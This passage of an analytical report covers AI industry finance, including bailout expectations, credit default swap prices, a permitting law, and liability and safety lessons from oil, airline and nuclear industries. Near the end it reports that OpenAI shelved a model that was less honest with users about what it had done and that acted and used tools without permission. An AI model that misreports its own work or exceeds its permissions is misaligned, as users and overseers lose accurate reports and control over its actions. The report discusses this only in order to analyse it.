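An AI bust would also leave less behind than the telecom bust did. Much of the cost of a fiber network goes into digging trenches and laying cable that can last for decades, and an owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Cloud companies usually expect their servers to last five or six years. By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate, if a typical AI campus sat idle until its computing equipment was worthless, the building and grid connection would preserve at most about a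 third of the original investment. A new owner would have to buy new chips before it could sell any computing.

Old chips can keep earning money when computing power is scarce, so they don't become worthless on a fixed date. The power plants and transmission lines built for AI are more like fiber, since other customers may use them for decades.

Delay is much riskier for a lender seizing AI chips than for one seizing radio licenses, because chips age so fast. NextWave's licenses were worth more than three times its original bid after two and a half years in bankruptcy, because radio frequencies don't wear out. AI chips tied up in court for that long would have lost much of their value before anyone could sell them.

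## Whether investors expect a government rescue of AI companies

No contract obliges the US government to rescue an AI lab, a neocloud or Nvidia. Lenders might still expect a rescue, and if they do, they will probably charge these companies less interest than the risk justifies.

### How economists measure an expected rescue

Lenders charge a company a higher interest rate than they charge the government, and the difference is the company's credit spread. If a company has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if it did, they need a spread of about 3 percentage points to break even. If they see a 50 percent chance that the government would repay them, they need only 1.5 points.

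A low spread alone is weak evidence of an expected rescue, because the company may be safer than it looks. Economists therefore also check how much the spread rises when a company becomes riskier. If the chance of failure in the example doubles, the spread rises by 3 points when nobody expects a rescue, but by only 1.5 points when lenders think a rescue is 50% likely.

Viral Acharya, Deniz Anginer and Joseph Warburton applied this test to American bonds from 1990 to 2012 in *The End of Market Discipline?*. Spreads rose with risk at most financial companies but barely at the largest ones. In other industries, large companies had no such advantage. The economists estimated that the largest financial companies saved about 0.3 percentage points a year on borrowing on average, and more than a full point in 2009.

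Hett and Schmidt (2013), in *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations*, measured bailout expectations using the fact that a rescue usually protects lenders more than shareholders. Suppose bad news that cuts the value of a bank's shares by $100 million would normally cut the value of its bonds by $20 million. If investors see a 75 percent chance that the government will repay bondholders, the bonds should lose only $5 million.

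In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns by guaranteeing $30 billion of claims. Hett and Schmidt found that the debt prices of investment banks and other large financial companies then became less sensitive to each company's risk. The sensitivity almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, even though the government had not rescued it. The damage from that collapse and the rescues that followed may have persuaded investors that officials would not allow another such failure. Nonfinancial companies' debt prices kept responding to risk throughout, so a general change in markets cannot explain the result.

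In *TARP and Market Discipline*, Forssbaeck and Nielsen (2016) studied 123 American bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013. Raising a bank's estimated chance of receiving public capital by one standard deviation halved how much its spread responded to risk. The effect seems to have been temporary, and it disappeared when they left out the largest banks.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu found that investors came to see a rescue of the largest American banks as much less likely in the years after Lehman's collapse. Those banks also paid more to borrow relative to their risk. New rules for winding up a failing bank probably contributed to this change, since a government that can close a bank safely has less reason to save it.

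This research gives little reason to assume that lenders to technology companies expect a rescue. The government sometimes rescues companies outside finance, such as General Motors in 2009, but GM's bondholders still lost most of their money. If investors expected a similar rescue of an AI company, it would barely affect the company's bond prices.

### The price of insuring AI debt

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. At 3.85 percent, for example, insuring $10 million of debt costs $385,000 a year.

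The table shows three recent prices for five years of insurance. The last column assumes that lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default and that the government would not help. It overstates how likely investors think a default is, because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Yearly price | Approximate yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
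| Oracle | Mid-July | 1.98% | 3.3% |
| CoreWeave | November 25 | 15.34% | 26% |
| Oracle | December 4 | 3.85% | 6.4% |

*AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, by 赵, gives the July price. Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) gives the CoreWeave price, which was a high reached during the day. All three prices were records at the time.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt nearly doubled in less than five months. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Investors were reacting partly to reports that OpenAI, one of Oracle's main customers, had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. The news would probably have worried Oracle's lenders much less if they had been sure that the government would pay OpenAI's bills.

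Nvidia's lenders also became worried in July, when newspapers reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's data center in Ohio and was separately considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of chips. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt with credit default swaps then had its largest rise within a day since active trading in the swaps began the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5 percent that morning.

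The jump in July is strong evidence that investors were not certain of a rescue. If they had been sure the government would repay Nvidia's bondholders, the insurance would have been almost worthless before and after the news. If they had been sure it would save OpenAI, guaranteeing OpenAI's obligations would have added little to Nvidia's risk.

But the jump could have happened even if lenders believed a rescue was possible. In the earlier example, doubling the risk doubles the spread whether lenders see no chance of a rescue (from 3 points to 6) or an even chance (from 1.5 to 3). Oracle's December price fits a 6.4 percent yearly chance of default with no chance of a rescue, but it fits equally well an 8.5 percent yearly chance of serious trouble with a one-in-four chance that the government would then repay the lenders. An economist would need a good independent estimate of Oracle's risk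 to tell which is right, and nobody has a long record of how AI data center companies fail.

Demand for default insurance can also push up its price. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that investors were buying swaps to protect against defaults by CoreWeave, Oracle and other heavily indebted companies. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) found the greatest stress at data centers that depend on future revenue. Some buyers may use Oracle's swaps to hedge against a wider AI slump. The price would then exaggerate Oracle's own risk and could hide a small discount for an expected rescue.

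Forssbaeck and Nielsen found that the 2008 crisis made lenders more alert to risk at banks in general, while a higher chance of rescue made them less alert. The sharp price movements of late 2026 could likewise reflect alarm among lenders who still see some chance of a rescue.

No comparable test exists for OpenAI or Anthropic because they rely mostly on shareholders' money. The closest substitute is the price of their suppliers' debt. On that evidence, an expected rescue has not kept borrowing cheap for Oracle or CoreWeave, though borrowing might have been even more expensive without it.

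### The "backstop" episode of November 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House's science and technology office asking for federal help with the AI buildout. According to a later letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), OpenAI wanted to use a tax credit for chip factories to subsidize AI data centers. It also wanted grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries it considers important to national defense.

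On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could lower the cost of financing. She said it would also "increase the loan to value", letting a company borrow more for each dollar its owners put in. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly". That evening Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

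Friar's first answer was economically sound. If lenders will finance 70 percent of a project, owners can build a $33 billion data center with $10 billion of their own money. If a guarantee persuades lenders to finance 90 percent, the owners can build a $100 billion one with the same $10 billion. In the model by Cordella and colleagues, companies that can borrow more in this way take more risk.

The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies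 that make bad decisions.

Senator Warren was not reassured, and in a letter on November 18 asked Sacks and the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, whether they had discussed or planned any support for AI companies. Warren suspected that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. The letter cites OpenAI's debts, losses and requests for aid, but these are weak evidence of its motives because one would also expect them from a fast-growing company that wants cheap financing.

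Sacks's refusal is also weak evidence, because it was not binding. Still, the episode showed that openly guaranteeing an AI lab's data centers would be politically damaging, since OpenAI dropped the idea within hours.

Nvidia's later guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus is more informative about investors' expectations. If the campus's lenders had been confident that the government would rescue OpenAI, they would have had less need for a private guarantor.

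### The permitting law

Critics have also described the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, known as BAAJA, as a bailout. The law speeds up approval of power lines, pipelines and other projects. President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026, after the Senate passed it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176.

Opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge its federal environmental review, down from up to six years. Courts can send a flawed review back to the agency for correction but can no longer cancel the project's approval because of it, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Only people who commented during the review can sue.

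In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) concede that the bill does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a rescue, but they call it a covert bailout, a term they take from the law professor Cheryl Block. An overt bailout gives a company cash or a credit guarantee, while a covert one helps a struggling business through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They see the SEC letter on data center bonds as part of the same effort.

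*The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, by Sarah Bloom Raskin and Kristina Karlsson (2026), compares the law with the deregulation of savings and loan associations in the 1980s. Congress loosened the rules for these struggling lenders in 1980 and 1982, many of them then took greater risks, and the eventual rescue cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Raskin, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, expects a financial bailout of AI companies to follow the regulatory one.

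The comparison leaves out deposit insurance. The federal government insured the savings associations' deposits, and the 1980 law raised the limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Deregulation therefore let the associations gamble with money that taxpayers had guaranteed. BAAJA does not guarantee any AI company's debt. It may help a developer finish a data center sooner and at lower cost, but the developer and its lenders still lose their money if nobody rents it.

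Supporters argue that the law moves losses away from the public. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) says data centers will have to pay more than the costs they impose on the grid, and the extra money will lower other customers' bills. It also says the law protects households from having to pay when a data center closes or never opens. If those rules work, they would weaken companies' incentive to request more power than they need, much as Ohio's contracts did.

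Raskin and Karlsson accept that data centers must pay for the power they take from the grid, but expect the charge to push companies toward building their own gas plants. Evergreen Action predicts the opposite, because faster approval of power lines should make grid power easier to get. Environmental groups quoted by Chow (2026), in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’*, share Raskin and Karlsson's worry about gas. A company that builds its own plant at least bears the loss if it doesn't end up needing the power, unless public lenders finance the plant.

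Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the bill would help data centers but is not an unqualified gift to them. That seems right. BAAJA benefits the industry and could encourage more building, but it is poor evidence that the government will cover the industry's losses. The law does not seem to have reassured Oracle's lenders, since the cost of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record the day after Trump signed it.

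Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also criticize a policy more closely related to safety. On November 12 the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. It presented the change as an update to aging rules, while Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say it would protect AI developers from paying for damage caused by hacks. If agencies adopt such limits, some losses from an unsafe model would fall on the victims instead of its developer, even without a government loan or guarantee.

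### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on November 23, and Trump claimed credit (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). The board, citing advice from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk.

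Nvidia's shares rose sharply, and some critics called the intervention the first government bailout of the AI industry. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders: "If AI companies fail, Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers." The worry also appears on the right. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Horowitz (2026) cites the episode as proof of the government's entanglement with the industry.

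The episode was not a bailout, because Nvidia was highly profitable and in no danger of failing, and the government gave it no money and guaranteed none of its debt. Shareholders gained because they valued Huang's leadership, and they would have gained in the same way if the board had acted alone.

The episode is better evidence of what a president might do later. An administration that cares who runs Nvidia would probably also care whether Nvidia could pay its debts, so investors could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance of a rescue.

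If investors did expect a rescue, the effect was too small to calm credit markets. On November 25, two days after Huang's return, the costs of insuring Nvidia's, Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt all hit record highs. Other bad news may have outweighed any reassurance, and two days of prices are too little evidence to be sure. But shareholders and lenders clearly did not react as they would to a public guarantee of Nvidia's debt, which should have made that debt much cheaper to insure.

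### Could rivals replace a failed lab?

Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed lab is plausible if the lab fails because its rivals are better. Suppose five labs each spend $40 billion a year on computing power, and one loses its customers to the others. Total demand is still $200 billion, so the surviving labs can take over the failed lab's leases, and the government has little reason to step in.

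The argument fails if customers cut their spending on AI by 40 percent. The five labs together could then support only $120 billion a year of computing. Their landlords and suppliers would lose $80 billion a year even if three labs stayed healthy, because no rival would want the empty data centers. OpenAI's customers could switch to another lab's models, but that lab couldn't take over OpenAI's rent payments.

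The links between companies make this second case a serious possibility. By November 2025, OpenAI had signed $1.1 trillion of agreements with chip and cloud companies, according to Quartz. The market reactions described above suggest that investors already expect OpenAI's troubles to hurt Oracle and Nvidia. Axios warns that in "circular" deals, where suppliers invest in their own customers, a problem at one company is a problem for both.

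Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, told Quartz that OpenAI was making deals with so many partners that they would not want it to fail. He also said that most AI spending came from a few very rich companies that could afford to lose the money. Both observations can be true, since Google could probably absorb a large loss on AI, whereas CoreWeave might not survive one.

In a general slump, then, officials would have more reason to support suppliers, lenders or credit markets than to save any particular lab. That could still encourage risk beforehand, because lenders who expected support would finance more data centers, which would make computing power easier for labs to rent. But a lab's owners could not count on keeping their shares, so they would have much less reason to be careless than if they expected to be rescued.

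The government could already use Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act for such a rescue, since it lets the central bank lend to companies outside banking in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Raskin warns that Trump could use emergency powers to reward favored companies without going to Congress, and doubts that the Supreme Court would stop him. Bypassing Congress matters because Democrats take control of it in January 2027, and House Democrats voted 165 to 46 against even the permitting law, according to Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026).

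Since 2010 the law has required the Fed to lend through programs open to many companies and barred it from designing one to save a single firm. In 2020 it used such a program to support the corporate bond market, mainly by buying the debt of companies that had investment-grade ratings before the pandemic. A similar program today could help the hyperscalers, including Oracle, whose BBB- rating is the lowest investment grade. It would not directly help an AI lab that has no credit rating or bonds.

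## How liability and financial pressure affect safety in other industries

The German savings banks made safer loans after losing their guarantee, but lending safely has little in common with testing an AI model well. Oil wells, airlines, factories and nuclear plants are closer comparisons, because cutting costs there can injure people or poison water, and regulators record the damage.

### Texas oil wells

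When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that oil and salty water do not leak into groundwater. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state has to pay. A driller with $1 million of assets can lose at most $1 million, even if its wells could do $10 million of damage, so it has little reason to spend money preventing the other $9 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains. It resembles the moral hazard of a guarantee, except that the protection comes from bankruptcy law.

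In June 2001, Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond against environmental damage. Previously, most producers could pay a $100 yearly fee instead. A company with up to ten wells could cover them with a $25,000 bond. Nearly every company bought its bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the company went out of business and left damage behind. Insurers usually charged 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond's value each year ($250 to $625 for a $25,000 bond), but they could ask a financially weak company or one with a poor safety record for 15 percent ($3,750).

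In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the rule's effects. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months long before, so companies that renewed just before the rule took effect were much like those that renewed just after. According to the online appendix, about 15 percent of producers left the industry during that year, up from 9 percent the year before. Among the smallest fifth of companies, the share that left rose from 17 to 28 percent. Among the largest fifth, which already had enough assets to pay for most accidents, it stayed at 7 percent.

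The environmental record improved. Companies that went out of business left 65 percent fewer abandoned wells per site they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

These environmental estimates are less certain than the ones for exits. Blowouts and violations are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after, and something else could have changed in the meantime. No other Texas rule from those years seems to explain the improvement. Comparing Texas with neighboring Louisiana reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 percent.

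Part of the improvement came from careless companies leaving. In an earlier version of the study, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), Boomhower found that the companies that left had committed 42 percent more violations per well than those that stayed. But among companies that stayed in business throughout, blowouts also fell by 62 percent and violations by 16 percent, though the violations figure is imprecise. These companies seem to have become more careful once they, or an insurer that could raise their premiums, had to pay for the damage.

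The protection has since weakened because Texas did not raise the bonds as costs grew. Plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to Oil & Gas Watch. A company with more than 100 wells can cover them all with a $250,000 bond, which would pay to plug about 12 of them at $20,000 each. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had nearly 8,900 wells without an established owner. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, put the cost of cleaning up such wells at $202 million.

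Large companies can also avoid the cost of cleaning up a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than idle wells that had not, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Some sales happen for legitimate reasons, since a small company with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. But companies in any industry with large potential damages could avoid liability in a similar way. An AI company, for example, could put a dangerous product into a subsidiary with few assets.

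### Companies that run short of money

The Texas drillers became more careful when they had more to lose. In other industries, companies in financial trouble have become less careful, probably because safety spending is easy to postpone. Replacing a worn part costs money this year, but leaving it in place might not cause an accident for a decade.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's accidents the following year. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

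Rose also compared each airline with itself over time, because good managers might make an airline both safe and profitable, which would link the two even if money had no effect on safety. In this comparison, the link became stronger. It was concentrated in small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. Profits had no clear effect at large airlines, perhaps because those airlines could borrow more easily or because the government inspected them more closely. Accidents are so rare that this difference between small and large airlines could be due to chance, but Rose found a similar and much clearer difference in reports of less serious incidents.

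However, a later study by the management researcher Peter Madsen examined 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their recent level, BYU News reported. They were least safe when they were close to their profit targets. A manager who can hit a target by delaying some maintenance is more tempted to do so than one who will miss it anyway, so pressure to meet a goal may matter more than a shortage of money.

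*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used government records of injuries at individual American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were 5.6 percent higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 percent higher. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt.

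Something else, such as rapid growth, could still have both raised debt and made work more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed cash flow at some companies but not others: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by about 8 to 12 percent. Each comparison could be flawed, but unrelated flaws are unlikely to produce similar results all three times. The effect was largest at companies that already had a lot of debt.

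Lenders can make the problem worse. A loan contract often lets the lender intervene if the borrower's finances deteriorate past an agreed point. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) provides evidence that workplaces become more dangerous after lenders gain this power, because lenders press the company to cut costs. This gives reason to doubt that market discipline will make AI companies safer. A lender wants its money back, so it will object to reckless expansion, but it may also object to an expensive safety program.

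More money does not always make a company safer. High metal prices bring a mine more cash but also make it more expensive to stop work for repairs. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when prices rose. Injuries fell only when a mine received extra cash without its output becoming more valuable. Similarly, an AI lab in a boom can afford more testing but loses more money with each week of delay.

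### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

American electric utilities used to own all of the country's commercial reactors, and regulators let them recover most of their costs from customers. From the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at the market price. Those companies' owners bore losses that utility customers would once have shared. Some policymakers feared that the companies would neglect safety to save money.

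*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they show no sign that safety got worse. The sold reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which could have caused more accidents.

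Hausman suggests that the new owners took care because a safety problem can shut a reactor down. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A shutdown would cost its owner $720,000 a day, or almost $22 million a month, before any repairs. A utility that could pass some of this loss on to its customers had less reason to prevent it. Better management is another possible explanation, since some buyers already ran several reactors and had more experience than a utility with only one.

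This result is compatible with the airline and workplace studies because the reactors were making large profits, so their owners had a lot of money to lose but were not short of it. Hausman warns that a plant close to shutting for good might skip repairs, since it has few future profits to protect. The result also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The study counts minor events because nobody can measure the chance of a meltdown directly. An owner can have good reasons to prevent a month-long outage and still do too little to prevent a disaster whose cost would fall mostly on other people.

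### The Price-Anderson system

In the 1950s, private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a fund for victims and capped what the industry could owe. At first, plant owners bought $60 million of private insurance and the government promised to cover up to $500 million beyond that. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's coverage with payments from the industry.

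Today the money comes in layers. The amounts below are from the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Limit for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The damaged plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Another 5 percent, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
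| Damage above the cap | Victims, unless Congress provides more | No fixed amount |

The owners pay into the pool only after an accident. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with a single reactor would pay 1 percent of the damage from its own accident, and its competitors would pay most of the rest. If the damage came to $50 billion, nearly $34 billion of it would exceed the cap. The law commits Congress to consider how to compensate victims for the excess, and Congress could charge the industry more or use taxpayers' money.

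The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the liability cap encouraged private investment in nuclear power. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy that weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how likely a severe accident is.

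Even a large subsidy from the liability cap would not prove that the cap makes nuclear plant owners less careful. Without it, bankruptcy would still limit what an owner could lose, so a company worth $5 billion would treat a $50 billion accident much like a $500 billion one. An owner also loses its reactor in a serious accident, and the law does not require other companies to replace it. Because every owner pays for every other owner's accident, owners also have a reason to watch one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

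But sharing the bill reduces the owner's loss even when the damage is far below the cap. In the $10 billion example, a company worth $5 billion could lose everything under ordinary liability but would owe the pool only $100 million. It is hard to test whether inspections by insurers, rivals and regulators make up for that, because every commercial reactor in the country has operated under the same law.

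Japan's experience suggests that removing the cap would not be enough. Japanese law did not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost far more than the plant's operator, TEPCO, could pay. The government lent TEPCO money to compensate victims and took control of the company in 2012. Shareholders lost most, but not all, of their investment. In practice, the government had implicitly guaranteed TEPCO's liabilities, because it needed the company to survive to pay victims and supply electricity.

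### Proposals to insure AI disasters

An AI disaster could also cost more than any developer is worth. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a version of the nuclear system for the companies that build the most capable models. A developer would be liable for a catastrophe caused by its AI even if nobody could prove negligence, and victims would not have to work out which of its suppliers or customers to sue. The law would require the developer to buy insurance and would cap its liability. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks, inspect the developer and charge more if it was careless.

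In a companion paper from the same year, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. If a lab had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, its annual fee would be $1 billion, and it could save $500 million a year by halving the risk. Because the lab pays in advance, the incentive works even for a disaster so bad that nobody would be left to sue.

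The fee would be hard to set because insurers have little experience with AI catastrophes. Trout would therefore survey experts, including the developers' own, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. If the fees did not reflect how careful each lab was, the program would create the same moral hazard as an ordinary public guarantee against damage claims.

Later papers also compare AI with nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, though it concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also favors layers of state-backed insurance, but predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind of incident needs. Investigators can usually trace radiation to one plant, whereas a cyberattack might involve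 a lab's model, a criminal who misused it and a victim that had ignored security updates.

In a 2025 follow-up, Trout compared cases in which insurance had reduced harm with cases in which it had made customers careless. Trout favored requiring labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer or one the labs owned together, and barring a lab from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

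Private insurers have become less willing to cover large AI risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. The next month it reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. This strengthens the case that the government would have to provide the top layer of cover, but it also suggests that insurers do not yet know how to price the risk.

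Compulsory insurance is more likely to make a company careful if the company could otherwise avoid paying for the damage it causes. Small drillers in Texas could do so before insurance was required, so even imperfect premiums gave them more reason to be careful. For a company rich enough to pay for its own accidents, the same insurance could weaken the incentive to avoid them.

### Damage claims and debt payments

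These studies suggest that two kinds of financial relief can have opposite effects on safety. The Texas drillers showed that a company has less reason to prevent damage when it can escape claims for it, while the workplace study suggests that a company may spend more on safety once it no longer struggles to pay its lenders.

A guarantee for a data center or power plant mainly relieves financial pressure, since it leaves victims' claims against the company in place. On this evidence alone, a guarantee that reached a cash-strapped AI lab could make it somewhat more careful. The effect would probably be small if the support went to a utility or to a rich company such as Google, since profits made no clear difference to safety at the large airlines.

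The safety benefit of a guarantee depends on what the company does with the savings. Suppose a lab owes $80 billion at 8 percent interest and pays $6.4 billion a year. If a guarantee lowers the rate to 5 percent, the lab saves $2.4 billion a year, some of which could go to testing. But if the lab uses the guarantee to increase its debt to $128 billion, it pays $6.4 billion a year again. The models of guarantees predict this extra borrowing, and Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies with more debt.

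Extra borrowing can also reduce what a lab's owners would lose if the lab harmed others. Suppose a lab has $50 billion of assets and no debt, and its model causes $40 billion of damage. The victims can recover everything, and the owners lose $40 billion. If the lab had financed $30 billion of those assets with secured loans, its lenders would be repaid first, leaving $20 billion for the victims. The owners would lose only the $20 billion they had put in. A guarantee that made those loans possible would bring the lab closer to the position of the Texas drillers, even if it did not cover accidents.

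If an AI lab expects the government to rescue it, that is more dangerous than a government guarantee on its buildings, because a rescue might pay the victims and still leave the owners with some of their investment, much as Japan's rescue of TEPCO did. A legal limit on liability, such as the one the White House has proposed for cybersecurity incidents, would reduce a lab's potential losses more directly.

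## How AI labs have traded speed against caution

None of the public support described so far guarantees a frontier lab's own debts or leases, so nobody can observe how a lab with such a guarantee treats a dangerous model. The closest evidence is how labs without one behaved in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and both still accepted some delay for safety.

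### OpenAI's delayed and canceled models

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI uses that term for a model that might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

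OpenAI also paused certain training runs for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger runs for longer. These used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI restarted a large one on August 28.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had similar financial reasons to keep going. They made different choices, probably in part because OpenAI had just received worrying test results.

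OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the extra tests. It was the first model the company had classed as critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organizations and restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but canceled the release on September 28 because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, Jain said, and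 sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

The cancellation is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a product launch even at a company with enormous bills. But an agent that hides its mistakes or exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so the cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue to prevent a disaster its customers would never notice.

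OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so customers still had a new model to buy. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited at most two months longer than planned.

On the day it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

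### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

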